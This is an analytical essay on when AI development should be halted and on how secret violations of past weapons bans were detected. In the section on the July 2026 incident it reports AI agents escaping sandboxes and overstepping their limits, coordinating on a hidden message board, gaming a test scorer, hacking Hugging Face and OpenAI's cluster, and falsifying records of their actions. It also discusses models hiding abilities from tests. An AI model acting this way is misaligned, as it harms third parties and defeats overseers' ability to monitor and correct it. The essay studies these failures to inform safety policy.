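Capability tests and records of AI's role in research track the danger better than compute or loss, but somebody still has to decide which result would justify stopping. David Collingridge explained why this is hard in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and the problem is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's development, people can change its course easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing course is slow and expensive.

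The 2023 calls to pause AI came when people knew little about its harms. Amodei thinks those calls made little sense, and compares studying the models of the time to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought the time to slow down had come, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because in July a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had attacked another company. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet.

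Amodei's estimate is also a good argument against waiting for evidence. Negotiators needed about six years to agree on the 1987 missile treaty, and even the Montreal Protocol came two years after scientists reported the loss of ozone over Antarctica. If clear evidence of danger arrives only a year before a disaster, governments that start preparing then will probably be too late. Amodei may be right that safety researchers could have learned little from a pause in 2023, but governments could have begun developing ways to verify a pause, since that work doesn't require a dangerous model to study.

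### How a conditional commitment works

One response to the dilemma is to decide early what evidence would justify stopping, and to stop only if it appears. Open Philanthropy, an American funder of AI safety research, calls such promises "if-then commitments". They appeal to people with very different expectations, since someone who thinks AI will never become dangerous can sign one without expecting to give anything up. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments.

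A company making such a commitment first names a dangerous capability. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes an example from OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The policy rates a model's cybersecurity risk as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. After naming the capability, a company chooses a test for it, such as a set of hacking tasks.

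Next it sets a safety margin, because a model may be more capable than its latest score suggests. Suppose that a model would be dangerous if it could solve 60% of the tasks. Scores are rising by 3 percentage points a month, the company tests every three months, and better tools or instructions could add 10 points to any score. The company should then act when a model scores

60 − 10 − (3 × 3) = 41%

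If progress becomes twice as fast, the company should act at 32%. A margin that was adequate when the company wrote its policy can therefore become too small once AI speeds up research.

Finally, the company says what it will do if a model reaches that score. In its framework, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

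In July 2026 one of these tests caused harm. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent must break into software to obtain a secret code called a flag. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to keep it away from the internet and other agents.

The isolation had already failed during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May agents began leaving messages for each other in an internal store of software packages, and used it to reach the internet. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the store in early July did not realise how serious the problem was. Engineers rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages. The company then resumed testing, and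 by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve legitimately. Within hours the agents worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, which gave them the answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

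About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They used login details left exposed online, then exploited previously unknown flaws to run commands on the company's servers and take some private data. Many acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was outside their task or unethical, and a few refused to take part. The attack was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag.

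Agents then broke into OpenAI's own systems and gained full control of a research cluster. The company discovered what was happening only after a security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the break-in.

### A warning or a contained failure?

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get". The damage was small, and Amodei worries more about what more capable agents would have done if they had behaved the same way.

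Others see mainly a human mistake. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, says in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace* that people designed a test that rewarded only success, deliberately relaxed some of the security, and underestimated the model. Lawfare criticises OpenAI for describing the failure in a way that left out negligence. OpenAI's findings partly support this view. The company had software that monitors agents' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. When OpenAI later ran it on the records, it found that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

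Better precautions might well have prevented this attack, but similar failures have happened elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents acting against their developers' intentions. A day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, it described another model that had escaped its sandbox and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company paused that model. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal", but he considers the incident a turning point because models are now powerful enough for a failed test to damage real systems. That seems the most sensible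 reading, since a mistake that was harmless with weaker models is a warning once it lets agents break into another company.

An incident could be the condition for a halt. It is harder to dismiss than a test score, but it can trigger a halt only after some harm has been done, and only if someone notices it. After OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board, they were active for 11 days before the company found out. METR wants companies to keep a log of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst. A policy would also have to say in advance how serious an incident must be to trigger a halt, or the company will be deciding that while under pressure to carry on.

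Smaller halts can be almost automatic. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, argues in Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, that OpenAI relied too much on a judgement made at the start of the test. He thinks developers should reassess a task whenever an agent gains a new ability during it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule OpenAI has since adopted for its most serious alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

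### Why tests can miss a dangerous capability

Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy warned that capability tests were not good enough for the decisions people wanted to base on them. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the dangerous skill, but passing may show only that the model needs a harder test. OpenAI faced this uncertainty in August 2026, when it said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased Astra model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

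Harder tests are running out. In 2024, AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of the research papers in a test called CORE-Bench, and 15 months later their scores were close to the maximum. Anthropic reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR could measure with its tasks. Very hard tests have their own problems. Of the ExploitGym tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack, 93% were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved.

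Testers may also fail to bring out everything a model can do, a problem known as weak elicitation. The agents on the message board reached goals that Wijk and colleagues think none of them could have achieved alone, so testing each agent in isolation would have underestimated what they could do together. Behaviour can also depend strongly on the setup. When OpenAI ran its models on ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, their tendency to break into surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100. That is reassuring for ChatGPT's users, but someone who stole the model could run it without those instructions and software.

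A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident knew they were being tested, and OpenAI found that they frequently reasoned about how to satisfy the scorer. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. Agents had created false entries in about 7% of the records, though all of these entries were small experiments. The agents were trying to look successful and, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But a model could use similar methods to hide an ability that would cause its developer to stop.

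A company can use a dangerous model long before releasing it. The attack on Hugging Face came mainly from an unreleased OpenAI model that lacked some of the safeguards on the company's public products. An unreleased model can also speed up research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR also doubts the value of asking staff how much AI helps them, because people judge this poorly.

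In September 2026 Anthropic proposed more direct evidence in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and published a snapshot of three internal measures: how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people can oversee and interrupt the actions of AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The first two would be most useful together. If AI does more of the research each month while people's ability to oversee it does not improve, that is a reason to slow down even if no single model has failed a test. For these measures to define a stopping point, a company would have to commit to acting when they reached a particular level, and outsiders would have to check its figures.

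### What became of the promises to halt

Companies wrote most of their commitments when the dangerous capabilities still seemed distant, and have weakened some of them since. OpenAI originally said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. It revised its framework in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. A company that fears losing customers has a reason to want this exception, but if every company adopted it, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

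The revised framework kept the promise to halt development at the Critical level. Anthropic had also agreed to pause if it discovered certain capabilities, but it "dialed back that language" in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

The Hugging Face attack raised the question of whether OpenAI had already crossed its own threshold. Its models had found and exploited unknown flaws without human help, and some safety experts told Platformer that this met the definition of Critical. But the definition also requires a model to do this in "many" well-defended critical systems, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a few companies' servers qualify. OpenAI did not answer when Platformer asked.

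On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, which had not taken part in the attack, might be at the Critical level. The company later announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also postponed its largest planned training run and kept many uses of Astra on hold until they met stricter security requirements. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. The promise therefore had some effect, and OpenAI acted on a possible danger without waiting for proof. But the pause was much narrower than a halt to all further development of the model.

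OpenAI then said it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. The company had good reason to, because it had learned that a model could do harm during training and testing. But a commitment is worth little if a company can rewrite it just as it takes effect. Anthropic, meanwhile, said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

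In September OpenAI suggested a stricter approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that companies should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally they would write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence, as the aviation and nuclear industries do. A developer that needed a safety case would have to stop if it could not show that training was safe, whereas the older policies let training continue unless a test reveals a danger. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new and unpredictable behaviour appears as models become more capable. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out separate safeguards for research, use by its own staff and public release.

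### False alarms and missed ones

No test will be right every time, so anyone who sets a stopping point must decide which mistakes to risk. Suppose that one new model in 20 is dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of dangerous models but also 10% of safe ones. The probability that a flagged model is dangerous is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

About two-thirds of the alarms would therefore be false, but pausing at each one may still be worthwhile. If missing a dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as pausing for a safe one, a pause is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above about 1%. A model that passes the test has only a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, so the developer can go ahead.

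Now suppose that half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognise the test and hide their abilities. The test then catches only 45% of dangerous models, and a model that it clears has a 3% chance of being dangerous. With the same costs and a test this unreliable, the developer should pause whatever the result until there is a better test.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what people have to give up. Pausing one suspicious task for half an hour does very little harm, so OpenAI can treat every unexplained serious alert as real. Halting the whole industry for a year would postpone medicines and other benefits, and if the warning turned out to be wrong, people would find the next one harder to believe. According to Platformer, many people online dismissed even the Hugging Face attack as marketing. It therefore makes sense to use sensitive triggers for short, narrow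 pauses and require stronger evidence for long, broad ones. The exception is a danger that could become irreversible before the stronger evidence arrives.

### Who should decide?

The company developing a model knows the most about it and can stop fastest. But it bears the full loss from a false alarm, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a missed danger. In the example above, a company that bore only a tenth of that harm would want to pause only if the probability of danger exceeded 9%, rather than 1%. It would keep going after the unreliable test cleared a model, though everyone else would want it to stop. Investors can add to the pressure to continue. Axios cites a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings about AI. Anthropic also argues that a company that paused alone would mainly hand the lead to another, according to The Statesman's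 *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*.

Outside evaluators have less to gain from continuing, but they depend on the company for access. OpenAI did not pay for the Hugging Face investigation, but the agreed scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could say that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence, and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, but readers could not judge that evidence for themselves. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that AI companies should give investigators the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and that if they refuse, the law should require it after serious incidents.

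A government can order every company in its territory to stop, including those that never promised to. California and the European Union already have rules on AI safety, and OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices fit them. But officials may misjudge the evidence or use their power for other purposes. Alan Rozenshtein, an editor at Lawfare, argues that American export controls already work as a "kill switch" for frontier models, without giving companies a fair process.

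An international body could apply the same threshold to rival countries, which no national government can do. OpenAI says it will support compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. But governments would have to agree on the threshold in advance, because they could not negotiate one in the few months Amodei expects to have.

These parties could each make a different decision. A company could be required to stop as soon as a test or incident reached an agreed level, while an evaluator examined the evidence and a government decided whether work could resume. This would keep the advantage of the company's speed without letting it clear itself to resume. It would still depend on the company noticing and reporting the result, and in July 2026 OpenAI did not know for days that it had anything to report.

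## How was secret continuation found or missed under past bans?

A government can also break an agreement on purpose and hide it. The Soviet Union, Iraq and Syria each ran a large weapons programme for about ten years or longer after promising not to have one. Inspectors' powers under the bans they broke ranged from none to regular visits. To monitor limits on nuclear tests, governments have relied mainly on instruments in other countries.

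### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the treaty at first but changed its position in 1971, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* records that it took effect in March 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

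The Soviet government decided to expand its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to around 1972 and says the aim was to use genetic engineering to make microbes better suited to war than natural strains. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation founded in 1974 that employed 30,000–40,000 people. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on weapons under civilian cover, in addition to five military ones. The cover was convincing because a factory can use the same tanks to grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons. Even Biopreparat's managers did not know how their superiors made decisions, and they learned of some military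 plans only by chatting with army scientists.

In April 1979 workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours and blew anthrax spores over part of the city. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) reports that people fell ill up to 4 kilometres downwind and animals up to 50 kilometres away. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

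The United States accused the Soviet Union of a violation in 1980 but had no right to inspect the plant. The Soviet story about contaminated meat was plausible, since animals in the region did catch anthrax, and it persuaded some Western scientists, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped convince Nixon to give up biological weapons. But local pathologists had hidden tissue samples from the KGB, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. In 1992 Meselson took a team to the city, mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Sahl and colleagues later sequenced the bacterium from two victims' tissue and found no sign of genetic engineering, so the samples proved the leak but could not reveal the more advanced work elsewhere.

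Defectors revealed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain and described it as ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but their hosts kept them away from some of the equipment. That December, Biopreparat's deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov, visited American sites in return. His superiors had always told him that the United States was cheating too, but he saw that it had stopped, and he defected the following year.

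In 1992 the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation and ordered an end to the work, which had continued for 17 years after the convention took effect. Under Vladimir Putin, officials have returned to saying that the programme was purely defensive, and Zilinskas notes that the military institutes are still closed to outsiders. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* finds considerable uncertainty about how much of the programme Russia has dismantled. The defectors could describe their own work but could not confirm that it had stopped after they left.

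### Iraq's nuclear programme

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check it. Thome (1992), a former agency official, explains that before 1991 the IAEA knew only what its inspectors saw twice a year at the declared buildings of the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. The inspectors counted the reactor fuel and found it all there. The agency could in principle ask to see other sites, but had never used that power to look for a hidden one.

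In other buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium for a bomb, and they built larger plants elsewhere. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimated that the programme used equipment and labour worth $5–10 billion between 1981 and 1991 and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Western intelligence agencies overlooked its main enrichment method, which used large electromagnets, partly because the United States had abandoned it as inefficient after the Second World War.

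Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed its secret nuclear weapons programme, because the ceasefire required Iraq to let inspectors go wherever they wanted. Iraq still tried to hide the work. Its April declaration listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha but left out the electromagnetic enrichment plants and the sites for developing weapons, according to an IAEA account reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Then an Iraqi engineer defected and described the enrichment magnets. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnets away from a military base while guards fired into the air.

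Iraq had also planned to take the uranium that inspectors were counting. The Middle East Policy Council describes a plan to divert highly enriched reactor fuel just after the routine inspection of November 1990 and have it ready for a weapon by April 1991. Inspectors visited about every six months, so they would have discovered the loss too late. The Gulf War interrupted the plan. UN inspectors learned of it only in 1995, after the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes fled to Jordan and the government expected him to reveal everything.

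The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers in countries that accept it. These countries must declare their uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, every building on a nuclear site, and nuclear research, even if it uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit most of these places with 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours', and wipe surfaces to check for uranium particles, which may remain long after the equipment has gone.

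An article published by the IAEA argues that if inspectors had had such powers in 1991, they would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. That is probably true, because they were already visiting the building next door. It is less clear that they would have found the plants elsewhere, since they would first have needed a reason to look there. The protocol is also voluntary. About 140 countries have brought it into force, but a government that intends to cheat can refuse it and accept the suspicion that follows.

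### Limits on nuclear tests

A nuclear explosion is much easier to detect from abroad than a laboratory. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect explosions by satellite or by the radioactive dust and sound waves they produced. They still allowed underground tests, because seismologists could not reliably distinguish a small test from an earthquake. Inspectors could have investigated doubtful tremors, but the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Both countries then moved their tests underground. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons.

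Seismologists later found better ways to recognise a test. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction at once, whereas an earthquake makes two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger waves along the surface. Comparing the surface waves with the faster waves that travel through the Earth usually distinguishes the two. For tests in hard rock, the magnitude *m* of the faster waves also gives a rough estimate of the yield *Y* in kilotons:

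*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(*Y*)

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons, which corresponds to a seismic magnitude of about 6.1. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the treaty was still waiting for Senate approval in the 1980s because of arguments over Soviet cheating. Some Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit. But American analysts had learned to estimate yields from tests in Nevada, where the rock absorbs more of the energy, so they tended to overestimate explosions elsewhere. An error of 0.3 in magnitude would make a legal 150-kiloton test look like one of about 377 kilotons. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site, and the treaty took effect in 1990. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the Soviet tests had been consistent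 with the limit.

A 1996 treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size. It has not taken effect because nine countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so or have withdrawn their ratification. Even so, its worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations is nearly complete and detected all six of North Korea's tests, the first of which was smaller than one kiloton.

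A country could still try to hide a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, which can weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 70. A one-kiloton test would then have a magnitude of about 3.1 instead of 4.5. American officials accuse China of holding such a test in June 2020, and cite a tremor of magnitude 2.75 recorded in Kazakhstan. By the formula above, an explosion of about 5 tons in solid rock or nearly 400 tons in a cavity could have caused the tremor. It could also have been natural.

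China denies the accusation that it has secretly tested nuclear weapons, and *Holding the line* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, praises the country's 30-year moratorium on tests as reliable. Rombach and Wirth, in *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, treat the accusation as unconfirmed. The American and Chinese governments have discussed China's nuclear forces in private amid American doubts about China's compliance, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). In September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to learn what a small nuclear test would look like. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, explains that the experiment imitated the kind of concealed explosion China is accused of.

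Governments tended to ban only what they could verify, and they tightened limits on nuclear tests as seismology improved. But politics also affected the limits. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a limit of 150 kilotons, although seismologists could already detect much smaller tests. The higher limit left both countries free to develop most of the weapons they wanted. The Biological Weapons Convention is an exception, since governments agreed to a complete ban that they could not verify. They were willing to do so partly because many of their military advisers considered biological weapons of little use.

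### Chemical weapons inspections and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has the most thorough inspection system of any ban on a whole class of weapons. Members must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. By July 2023, they had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes they had declared.

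The OPCW also inspects private industry, because many ordinary chemicals can be turned into weapons. The convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists. The strictest limits apply to chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin, and the lightest rules apply to those that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics. Companies report what they make, and inspectors compare the reports with the plant's equipment and records. The chemical industry helped design these rules, which let a company cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another country at short notice, but none has ever done so. A government that did would risk being publicly wrong or revealing how it knew where to look.

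Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed about 1,400 people. It joined under threat of American airstrikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed. The OPCW also confirmed that all 27 production facilities Syria had declared were destroyed.

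Inspectors soon suspected that the declaration was incomplete. They found traces of nerve agents at places where Syria had declared none, and the government amended its declaration 17 times. In 2017 its air force used sarin again. In 2021 the other OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights, but this made its government less cooperative. Shortly before Assad fell, the OPCW's director-general told members that the Syrian file "still cannot be closed", The News International reported. Inspectors had been almost certain for years that Syria was cheating, but they could not search the country without its government's help.

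Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 declared locations and more than 100 others that may have been involved. In May 2026 inspectors searched several of the undeclared ones. Abdulghany reports in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* that they found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, ingredients for sarin, and hexamine. Syrian forces used hexamine to stabilise sarin, and investigators had already found traces of hexamine after attacks, which helped to identify who was responsible. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Russia, Assad's former ally, questioned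 the findings and asked for further checks.

The search for Syria's chemical weapons may never be complete. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from one site after the Syrian authorities reported it to the OPCW. Israel bombed several known weapons sites after Assad fell, which may have destroyed evidence as well as weapons. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, that he did not expect ever to have a "100-percent accurate declaration". But cooperation has achieved more than a decade of pressure did. Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents by October, according to the state news agency's Jeles (2026), in *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that the country had destroyed at least 42 of the bombs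 by September.

### What exposed the cheating

| Programme | What inspectors could check | Time hidden under the ban | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Nothing | About 17 years | Defectors, then a new government |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons | Declared buildings, twice a year | About 10 years | Defeat in war, a defector and inspections anywhere |
| Syrian chemical weapons | Declared sites, and others with permission | About 11 years | Traces of chemicals, then a new government |

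Routine inspections did not uncover the main part of any of these programmes, because governments kept forbidden work away from the sites inspectors were due to visit. But inspections made cheating harder. Iraq had to build a second nuclear programme alongside the one it declared, and could not use its reactor fuel without risking discovery within months. Syria gave up most of its chemical weapons because it had to make a believable declaration.

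Physical traces were the most reliable evidence because they did not depend on anyone's honesty. But they usually proved only that something had happened at one place, and a government could offer an innocent explanation, as Soviet officials did when they blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on tainted meat. Defectors could describe a whole programme and tell inspectors where to look, but most came late. Vladimir Pasechnik defected 15 years after the Soviet Union founded Biopreparat, the bioweapons organisation he worked for. People who know of a violation may also say nothing, like the American scientists whom He Jiankui told about his work editing human embryos.

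Spies and satellites found less than one might expect. Western governments had suspected the Soviet Union for years but greatly underestimated its programme, and they missed most of Iraq's. They were looking for the methods they would have used themselves. Analysts assumed that nobody would enrich uranium with obsolete magnets, so they had little reason to look for a country making them.

### How much secrecy slowed the work

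Iraq spent ten years and billions of dollars without producing a nuclear bomb, while the United States built one in about three years during the Second World War. Iraq's much smaller industry explains part of the difference, but Iraq also had to make much of its equipment at home or buy it through front companies to keep the programme secret. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy also hampered biological weapons programmes, because scientists who could not talk to colleagues in other departments had trouble passing on practical skills that nobody had written down.

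Even so, the Soviet programme grew enormously after the convention. The government could pay for the inefficiency of secrecy, and its rivals had stopped competing. In Syria the ban was more effective despite the cheating. Assad kept enough sarin to kill civilians in 2017, but inspectors had removed most of the stockpile he could have used in a larger war. The comparison suggests that the need for secrecy seriously hinders a small country with inspectors nearby, much more than it does a superpower that nobody can inspect.

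### False accusations

Suspicion can also be wrong. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying fungal poisons over villages in Laos and Cambodia, after refugees described a "yellow rain". Meselson and his colleagues found that the yellow spots were mostly pollen in the droppings of wild bees. Most laboratories that looked for the poisons could not find them, but the American government never withdrew the charge. It had been too suspicious about yellow rain, just as Meselson had been too trusting about Sverdlovsk. Neither could reliably tell a real violation from a false alarm without visiting the sites.

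The false belief in Iraqi weapons had far worse consequences. The IAEA had dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme by the time inspectors left in December 1998, according to a statement carried by the Acronym Institute. But other reports that year claimed that Iraq was hiding parts for three bombs. The Washington Institute's *Uncovering Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1998) acknowledged that nobody could calculate what Iraq still had, because nobody knew exactly what it had started with. Iraq had added to the uncertainty by secretly destroying many of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records. Inspectors therefore could not account for all the weapons Iraq had once possessed, and the missing ones looked like a hidden stockpile.

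Defectors reinforced the mistaken belief that Iraq still had banned weapons programmes. One, code-named Curveball, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and American officials used his account to argue for war. He later admitted that he had invented it. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, plus separate nuclear inspections, without finding an active weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. American investigators later found no significant stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

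The failed searches should have reduced confidence that the weapons existed, but by how much depended on how good people thought the inspectors were. Suppose that officials began 70% sure that Iraq had weapons, and that inspectors would have found them 80% of the time. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that Iraq had weapons falls to

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3) ≈ 32%

If officials thought inspectors had only a 10% chance of finding hidden weapons, a failed search would lower their estimate that Iraq had such weapons only to 68%. Iraq's success in deceiving inspectors before 1991 made it easier to believe that inspectors would miss them. An accused country has difficulty clearing itself when a rival is suspicious enough to treat the lack of evidence as proof of good concealment. Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors also made him look guilty.

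### Programmes that nobody found

These cases probably make verification look better than it is, because historians can study only the programmes that somebody discovered. If five of ten secret violations were eventually exposed, every known case would have ended in exposure, although the true rate was one in two. It is also possible to underrate verification, since a country that keeps its promise leaves nothing to find and so looks the same as one that cheats successfully.

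Outsiders learned most of what they know about all three programmes after the government had collapsed or lost a war. South Africa fits the same pattern. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 but began a secret chemical and biological programme in 1981, and the public learned the details only in 1998, after the end of apartheid. This gives some reason to worry, because a government that stays in power and wins its wars may never have to open its archives.

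The known programmes were also unusually large. If Biopreparat averaged 30,000 employees, its staff worked about 450,000 person-years before Pasechnik defected. At that rate, a secret programme with 500 people would have about a 0.6% chance of losing a defector like him in five years. This estimate is very rough because it relies on one case, and the Soviet Union stopped most of its citizens from leaving. People in a freer country might talk much sooner. But a small programme also buys less equipment, needs fewer buildings and is less likely to have an accident that kills people nearby, so it could easily leave none of the evidence that exposed the large ones.

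## Could a secret AI programme be detected?

A secret AI programme would need chips, although it would leave no spores or uranium particles for inspectors to find. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that computing power is easier to monitor than data or algorithms, because large-scale AI development takes a lot of equipment that people can see, count and restrict.

Inspectors would have to look for secret work at both declared and undeclared sites. In a declared data centre, a developer could do forbidden work on the same chips that do permitted work. Satellite images would not reveal this, because they cannot show whether chips are serving customers or training a new model. A government could also run chips at an undeclared site, which inspectors would have to find first, and auditing every job at the known sites would not help them find it.

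### Auditing a declared data centre

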